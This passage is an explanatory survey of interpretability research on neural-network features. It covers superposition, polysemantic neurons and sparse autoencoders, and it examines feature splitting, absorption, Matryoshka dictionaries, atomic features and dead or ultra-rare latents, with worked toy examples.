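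Results from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello later seemed to count against the assumption about directions. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but a linear one could not. Chris Olah suggested that the network might be using different features from the ones the researchers had looked for. In another comment that Elhage and colleagues added to their paper, Neel Nanda reported that a linear probe could read the board in terms of "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white. Editing the activations along these directions also changed which moves the network predicted as legal. This is good evidence for directions, but not for superposition, since a network can use directions without having more features than dimensions.

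### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, describes how this happens. Their network resembles the first toy model, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features, has no biases, and is trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its hidden activations. Each input contains exactly one feature.

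Training increases a feature's weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start. With m neurons, the probability that two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both can stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up polysemantic. For 100 features, that is 25 neurons out of 100, or two or three out of 1,000. Lecomte and colleagues' experiments followed this trend.

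The two accounts differ on what happens in a wider network. Mixing caused by a shortage of neurons should stop once there are as many neurons as features, but incidental mixing should continue until there are roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features. Mixing also depends on how training starts. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained networks on 512 features. Among networks with more than 512 neurons, those that started with a negative bias ended up less mixed and had a lower loss than those that started with zero bias. Mixing brought no benefit there, so it must have been left over from how training started.

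A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably relies on two features never occurring together, and predicted that the mixing would vanish if the features often occurred together. The authors replied that unrelated features seldom do so in practice, but agreed that this needed testing. The penalty on activations used in the paper is also uncommon in real training. However, Lecomte and colleagues later found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

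Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found another cause of mixed neurons while trying to build models without superposition. Some of their models allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not give language models clean neurons, which ended the approach that *Softmax Linear Units*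 had begun.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that demonstrating superposition requires showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions, and that a list of neuron labels cannot show this. Some apparent mixing may also come from the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may contain the same word, so a neuron that seems to combine river banks with savings banks may only be responding to the word "bank".

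Incidental mixing probably doesn't fully explain mixed neurons in language models, though. It leaves each feature on one neuron, so it doesn't explain why Gurnee and colleagues had to add up the activations of three neurons to detect "social security" reliably. All of these accounts count against treating the neuron as the basic unit, but only superposition gives researchers a reason to look for more features than neurons.

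### From the theory to a tool

If superposition is real, sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, should find the features' directions. Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: using sparse coding, building models without superposition, and combining the two. They expected sparse coding to be a major engineering challenge because the dictionary for a large model might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

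In December 2022, three months after the toy model appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture tried a very simple version, described in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from random directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Only a few directions were active at a time, some were active more often than others, and their activity was correlated. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations without giving it the true directions. They scored the result by matching each true direction with the most similar latent and averaging the similarities.

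The SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions. That did happen when the sparsity penalty was too weak, but the penalty could vary by almost a factor of ten, and the dictionary could be one to eight times the true number of features, without making recovery much worse. Because the data fitted the method's assumptions exactly, the test showed that an SAE can find sparse directions where they exist, but it could not show that they exist in a language model.

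The Conjecture researchers also trained SAEs on a small language model with six layers. They had no known true directions to check the results against, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. On the artificial data, dictionaries agreed best when the smaller one had the correct size. On the language model they often disagreed, which also happens when features split. The researchers suggested several explanations, including that the dictionaries were too small, that there was too little training, or that the model had no consistent directions to find. Sharkey later said he strongly suspected too little training. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, which many readers had taken too seriously.

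### Were latents easier to interpret than neurons?

The first substantial results on language models came in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a latent automatically, they had GPT-4 describe it from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

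Latents scored far higher than the axes of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, latents were about as interpretable as the ICA directions, and in the last layer the improvement was minimal. Individual scores also varied widely despite the high averages. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

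These scores are not strictly a comparison with neurons, because the axes of the residual stream are not special. Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions. In the multi-layer perceptrons, where individual neurons should be meaningful, many latents were still more interpretable than neurons. But a large share of the latents there never fired, sometimes leaving fewer working latents than neurons.

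The scores don't test superposition either. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions have no room for extra features, yet their latents scored about as well. Larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations more accurately, but their individual latents were no clearer.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect what the model does. They gave it text ending in phrases such as "Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with the name of the other person mentioned earlier, and then changed that person's name. Copying a few latents from one version of the text to the other shifted the model's prediction towards the new name. Getting the same shift with principal components required copying more of them. In another test, removing a latent that fired on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. These tests are stronger evidence than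 the scores because they don't depend on how well a description fits a latent. However, they cover only one task and a handful of latents, and the dictionaries left out information that the model uses. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Three weeks later, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a multi-layer perceptron, where the comparison with neurons is fairer. One of the 512 neurons in their single-layer transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and found that more data made the latents seem sharper. They avoided more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because these might recover features that the network itself can't access. An SAE is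 built much like a layer of the network, so it should recover features about as well as the network does.

Bricken and colleagues picked several of the 4,096 latents they studied most closely and argued that each responds to something specific, affects the output accordingly and has no equivalent neuron. They argued separately that the typical latent is interpretable. They took no position on whether networks are really made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a simple number that would show whether an SAE was working, but did not find a satisfactory one.

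The lack of such a number became a bigger problem later, when *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. A random transformer has learned nothing, so a high interpretability score does not show that a latent matches something the network learned.

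## What did splitting and absorption show about SAE latents?

Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent in a small dictionary often became several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. If latents are the right unit, a larger dictionary should keep the smaller one's latents and only add new ones. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits, the next had three, and the largest had many more.

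### Finer features or composite latents?

Of the three base64 latents, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits, although at first all three seemed to cover the same text, which looked like a fault. The difference affects prediction because the tokeniser, which cuts text into the units a model reads, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. A single digit therefore never comes directly before another, and the digit latent gave digits much less support as the next token. The third latent's pattern was unclear until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. When they decoded the top examples for each latent, they found readable text only in the third latent's examples.

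Other splits also matched differences in what the model predicted. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the largest, a latent for "the" in machine learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would lie close together, and a small dictionary would summarise each cluster with one broader latent. If so, latents could still be the basic unit, and splitting would only show that the small dictionaries were too coarse. This explanation fits less well with the fact that latents merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the larger dictionaries didn't simply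 subdivide the smaller ones.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that splitting comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has two common features that often occur together and one rare feature, and an SAE has three latents. The SAE could learn one latent for each feature. Or it could leave out the rare feature and learn one latent for each common feature alone and a third for the two together. This second dictionary makes errors whenever the rare feature occurs, but when the common features occur together, it needs only one active latent instead of two. If the rare feature is rare enough and the penalty strong enough, the second dictionary has the lower loss. A larger dictionary may not solve this, because the SAE can use the extra latents for more combinations.

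Till applied this to the example of "the". The network might have separate features for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for topology. A small dictionary would combine the first two into one latent, and a larger one would also have room for the rarer combination of all three. The combined latents would point in similar directions because they share the component for "the", which would explain the clusters that Bricken and colleagues saw.

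Till also proposed a test, which was to penalize latents with similar directions and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. A reader tried this on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. This gives some support to Till's reading, but the reader didn't check whether the new latents were the separate components Till had predicted.

Both readings predict that latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, so researchers could not decide between them by finding more examples of splitting. To see what happened to the general latent once specific ones appeared, they needed a property they could check for in every input.

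### The first-letter test

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how SAE latents represent the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word. The model does this well, so it must have the information. Most SAEs in the study came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on this model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

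This task lets researchers measure a latent's recall, the share of correct cases on which it fires, because anyone can list every token that starts with S. A latent's top examples can show its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, but not its recall. A latent that doesn't fire on a tenth of all S words can have the same top examples as one that fires on all of them.

As a benchmark, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on the raw activations. They compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

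The individual failures are more informative than the gap in scores, which alone would be weak evidence against SAEs because the probes learned from labels and the SAEs did not. In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

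Latent 1085 also carried some of the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether the model used this component. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They called this feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

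Chanin and colleagues distinguished this from harmless splitting. Another SAE had one latent for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L", and together they still covered the letter. To measure absorption across hundreds of SAEs, the researchers therefore proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected the main latents for a letter, adding another only if it raised the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03.
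2. They listed the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired.
3. On those tokens, they estimated how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the right letter.
4. They counted a case as absorption if the most important latent had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

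The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on two other language models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, though they report that a range of values would work about as well. The measure also undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it writes its answer, and changes at the original word have little effect. More seriously, the evidence from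 language models covers only spelling, so the argument that absorption is general depends on the explanation of what causes it.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

Let p be the direction for the parent feature, "starts with S", and c the direction for the child feature, "short". Suppose both have length one and are perpendicular. The word "short" always starts with S, so c never occurs without p. The SAE receives p for other S words and p + c for "short".

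With one latent for each direction, the SAE rebuilds p + c by firing both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. Alternatively, the child latent can point along the sum of the two directions, shortened to length one. Firing it alone at strength √2, or about 1.41, rebuilds the same input exactly:

√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The parent latent now must not fire on "short", or it would add p a second time. Its encoder can prevent this by measuring p − c instead of p, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the penalty. If the parent feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27.

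Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues analysed partial absorption with a parameter δ between 0 and 1, where the child latent adds c + δp to the reconstruction and the parent latent measures p − δc. On "short", the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The input is still rebuilt exactly and the penalty is 2 − δ, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The penalty at full absorption is 1 in their proof, rather than √2, because the proof lets the child latent's direction grow longer. If the length is fixed at one, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases, from 2 to √2.

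This argument depends on the hierarchy, because if c sometimes occurred without p, the merged latent would wrongly add p. In Till's example the SAE needed an extra latent for the combination, but here it can change the two it already has.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with a toy model. They built inputs from four perpendicular features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and trained an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, without changing how often either occurred. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent combined the directions of both features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly. The model had enough latents and no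 superposition, so neither a small dictionary nor overlapping feature directions can explain the result.

Variations on the model weakened absorption but didn't remove it. In one, the parent's strength varied slightly. Its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and didn't fire at all when the parent dropped to 0.75. In another, the child occurred alone 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when the child was present. A version of the top-k SAE also showed clear absorption, since covering two features with one latent frees a place for another latent. The fix for shrinkage doesn't help here because absorption comes from rewarding sparsity in any form.

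Smaller dictionaries have problems too. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes parts of correlated features into the same latent. Minimizing reconstruction error causes this mixing, so weakening the sparsity penalty would not prevent it.

### Are dictionaries complete, and are latents atomic?

The first-letter test showed that general latents can fail to fire on inputs they should cover, but not whether the specific latents were basic features or combinations of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question. It defined a set of units as canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

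"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by adding latents to them from larger ones, a method called stitching. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added latent holds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent repeats information already there, and researchers can instead use it to replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE. The main experiments used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers divided the larger SAE's latents into two groups by whether their cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE reached 0.7.

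When they compared the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one fell below that threshold. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, about twice the larger SAE's gap. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features altogether. This fits both Bricken and colleagues' conjecture and Till's account, since both allow a larger dictionary to find something new.

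The latents that repeated old information were harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a combination would. Leask and colleagues used coloured shapes to illustrate the incentive to learn combinations. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each object. A larger dictionary can have one latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and activate only one for each object.

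To take such combinations apart, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption predicts the capital-E meta-latent, since it implies that a specific latent also carries the direction for its word's first letter.

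As a check, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small SAE trained on the network's activations, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine the latents of small ones.

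However, the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. The rest could be noise or information specific to Einstein that no list of general properties captures. A network that can tell Einstein from other famous German scientists must store some information of this kind. The second SAE is also trained for sparsity, so there is no more reason to call its meta-latents atomic than the latents they explain. For example, the latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

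Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, and advised researchers to choose the size that suits their task. They were uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their experiments are strong evidence that training ever larger standard SAEs won't find such units, but weaker evidence about other training methods.

### The Matryoshka reply

Two of these researchers, Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda, soon helped with an attempt to repair the method. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one large dictionary that contains several smaller ones, nested like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, they reconstructed each activation five times, using only the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all 65,536. The loss was the sum of the five reconstruction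 errors.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither p nor c, and its squared error is 2. If it fires, only c is missing and the error is 1. Every nested dictionary without the "short" latent adds the same extra error when the S latent doesn't fire, so training favors keeping the S latent active on "short". This effect should be weaker when parent and child are in the same group, because no reconstruction then contains one without the other.

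Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy model with a tree of 20 features. The standard SAE's parent latents did not fire when their children were active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost exactly. They then looked at a small transformer trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-words latent that still fired on the name.

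The comparison on Gemma 2 2B used SAEs with an average of 40 active latents per token. The baseline was BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also isolated concepts better. Removing the latents for one class of text hurt a classifier for that class more, and classifiers for other classes less, than it did with other designs. Most measures held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

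Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption is a product of the training objective and does not rule out SAEs. The drop in absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 supports this for first letters. But the new objective assumes that general features should come first and specific ones should add to them. A low absorption rate shows that the dictionary follows this order. It is weaker evidence that the network organises its own features the same way. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

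### Can an atomic latent be defined?

In 2026, researchers turned to what "atomic" should mean. One approach is to train SAEs to have more atomic latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes SAEs trained with a penalty on latents that other latents can reconstruct. The resulting latents occurred together less often and matched their descriptions better, although the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Narrower latents might also match their descriptions better without being more basic, but the case studies showed that a latent from an ordinary SAE often occurred together with several distinct latents from the new one, as it should if it had been a mixture of them.

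Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, based their requirements for SAEs on what an explanation needs. Each latent should stand for one concept and each concept should have one latent, with no concept missing, no unused latents and few latents active at once. They then tested more than 600 SAEs. For each latent, a language model read a description and tried to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fired on them. It ranked 61.8% of the sets perfectly for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activity, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap, which also appeared in Matryoshka SAEs, is small but unwelcome, because explanations rely most on the latents with the most activity.

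In the same study, Zhang and Wang found a pattern that absorption does not cover, which they call feature sharding. Two latents can have nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE, a latent that fired on "the" did so 316 times, and another that fired on possessives such as "whose" did so 57 times. They fired together only 7 times, yet adding either direction to the activations changed the model's output in almost the same way. A researcher would count two concepts based on when these latents fire, but might count one based on their effects.

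Zhang and Wang's definition also depends on a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. The researcher decides whether base64 is one concept or three, so we can't use the definition to determine which interpretation of feature splitting is right.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tried to derive atomic features from a network's representations. They assume that the network builds each activation from at most K directions out of a large dictionary, and that K is small enough for the features to be recoverable. They prove that no other recoverable dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than K directions per input, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K for some inputs. The theory doesn't cover features that need more than one dimension.

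The theorem requires the features in each combination to vary freely in strength, so it doesn't contradict the coloured-shapes example, where nine combined latents replaced six separate ones with only one active at a time. A "blue square" latent has a fixed ratio of blue to square, so it can't exactly reconstruct both a faintly blue square and a vividly blue one. Combined latents are efficient only when strengths are nearly fixed or some error is acceptable. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, varying the parent feature's strength made absorption incomplete, which is consistent with this.

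Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atoms even when its dictionary is too small to hold them all. The guarantee covers any atom that occurs often enough compared with the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit. As the dictionary grows, this combined frequency falls and the guarantee covers more atoms. A similar result holds for parents and children, but it determines only when each latent fires and leaves its direction partly arbitrary, because the SAE can shift some of the parent's direction between the two latents without changing when either fires. The proof also assumes that a child can be stronger than its parent, which rules out the exact form of absorption in the earlier calculation.

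The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and that parent latents lost to splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in all five larger ones. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

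They also followed a latent for words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four subgroups, such as those beginning with "ab" or "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, it fired on only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words. Those two subgroups had gained their own latents, which included part of the "a" direction. In larger dictionaries, a latent for all "a" words reappeared. The drop in coverage disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, so they suspect that overly tight sparsity causes most splitting.

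These results are the best evidence so far that some latents are more than products of dictionary size. They are weaker evidence about absorption than the 70% figure suggests. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the parent latent stopped firing on the child but kept the right direction, so a comparison of directions would still count it as a match. When Peng and colleagues compared firing patterns instead, about 60% of latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other. The latents that persist are only a few thousand of the 131,072 in the largest dictionary, and the others could still be combinations. The clearest cases of absorption come from token-by-token activations inside language models, where the absorption rate was still rising at 65,000 latents. Peng and colleagues did not test whether lost parent latents return in those activations.

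## Were dead, ultra-rare and dense latents training faults or facts about the network?

Besides splitting and absorption, researchers found oddities in how often latents fire. Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, and plotted a histogram of the densities in a dictionary. Some latents never fired. In many dictionaries, a separate cluster fired on only about one token in ten million. Later SAEs also had latents that fired on 10% to 50% of tokens, even though the method was designed to find rare features.

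Any of these groups could have been evidence against treating the latent as the basic unit. Dead latents were mostly training failures, and the ultra-rare cluster was a side effect of how the SAE was built. Dense latents are harder to dismiss as faults because many of them track quantities that the network represents on most tokens.

### Why latents die

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. If a latent's value before the ReLU is negative on every token, a slight change to its encoder weights leaves its output at zero, so their gradient is zero. The gradient for its decoder direction is also zero, because the SAE multiplies that direction by the latent's output. The latent then stays dead unless other parts of the SAE change enough to make it fire again. In a top-k SAE, a latent with positive values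 can also be dead if those values are never among the k largest.

Dead latents became a serious problem as dictionaries grew. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures.

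Some latents may have been dead because the SAE had run out of features to find, which would have been an important discovery about the network. Simple data can need fewer latents than the dictionary has. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. Only four latents fired, one for each arm, and the paper's theory shows that no more were needed.

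Researchers could test this explanation by reviving dead latents, because a revived latent should be useless if there is nothing left for it to represent. Bricken and colleagues revived them by resampling. At four points during training, they took each latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps and pointed its dictionary direction at a randomly chosen activation vector, favouring vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. They gave the latent small encoder weights so that at first it would fire only weakly and on similar inputs. Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents that looked interpretable, so there were still things left for the dictionary to represent.

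Gao and colleagues instead used an auxiliary loss that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the working ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. They also started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4. In their experiments on GPT-2, fewer dead latents meant better reconstruction.

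The remedies worked before anyone understood them well. Anthropic researchers used another method, ghost gradients, to give dead latents an artificial gradient. They later found that a bug had applied it to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse.

### Why some networks produce far more dead latents

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated whether a network's activations could cause latents to die. They trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of network. Almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. On ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

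They traced the difference to the average activation vector, μ. The value that latent i has before the ReLU, when training starts, splits into two parts:

wᵢ · h = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (h − μ)

Part of a latent's pre-activation is the same for every input, and only the rest depends on what the input contains. Suppose one entry of h is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets +10 from it on every input and always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Because the starting weights are random, which latents are dead before training begins is a matter of chance.

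The severity depends on γ, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derived the expected share of latents whose value never rises above zero:

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1, practically no latents should die this way. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the predicted share is 39%. Competition for places in a top-k SAE raises it to about 98% if only 64 of 8,192 latents can fire at once. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the actual death rate was 0.82 for latents that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that lose the competition.

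Simon and colleagues then subtracted μ, the suspected cause, from the activations. The share of latents dead at the start fell from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. The centred ESM3 dictionary also recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. An offset in the data had kept the dead latents from learning, even though there was plenty left for them to represent.

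The offset doesn't explain every dead latent. Some remained in a few layers after centring because the activations there varied mainly along a small number of directions. The offset is also unlikely to explain the dead latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. The sparsity penalty is a more likely cause there, because it pushes down any latent whose direction is not yet useful.

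By 2026, researchers could largely prevent dead latents by choosing the right settings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, reports that the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in a dictionary of 9,216. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a constraint on the SAE that kept the number near zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Researchers had dealt with dead latents by changing the method, without needing a different basic unit.

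### A shared direction that came from the tool

The ultra-rare latents seemed harder to explain. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found two peaks in the histogram of latent densities, at about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Almost all the latents near the 10⁻⁵ peak were interpretable, but almost none near the 10⁻⁷ peak were. More of the ultra-rare latents died with longer training, which suggested that they were already on their way to dying. Bricken and colleagues suspected that training had produced the cluster artificially, but they had not found the cause.

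Neel Nanda then replicated the work and found something that seemed to count against this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, reports that the ultra-rare latents had almost identical encoder directions, although their decoder directions looked random. SAEs trained from different random starting weights also arrived at the same encoder direction. An accident of training should differ between runs, so the recurring direction looked like a property of the transformer. Nanda examined the texts that activated it and the words it was related to, but found no obvious meaning.

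Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic proposed an explanation in the same notes. Their SAE subtracted a learned vector b from the activations before encoding them, and added it back after decoding. The encoder was therefore

z = ReLU(W_in(h − b) + b_in)

Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. If one of them is almost always 0 and its entry in b is 0.1, the encoder receives −0.1 from that neuron on nearly every token. A latent with a weight of 2 on the neuron then gets −0.2, which has the same effect as lowering the latent's bias.

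When a latent that has not found a useful direction fires, the gradient pushes its activity down. This lowers its bias and subtracts a small multiple of h − b from its encoder weights. For the weak neuron, h − b is negative, so the latent's weight on that neuron rises each time and the latent fires less. Its weights on the other neurons shrink towards zero. All such latents receive the same constants from the same weak neurons, so they end up pointing the same way. A new random start doesn't change the direction, because the transformer and the data are the same.

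This also explains the random decoder directions. A latent learns its decoder direction only when it fires, and these latents rarely fired. The shared direction did depend on the transformer, since it marks which neurons are weakly active, but there was no reason to think the transformer used it to represent anything.

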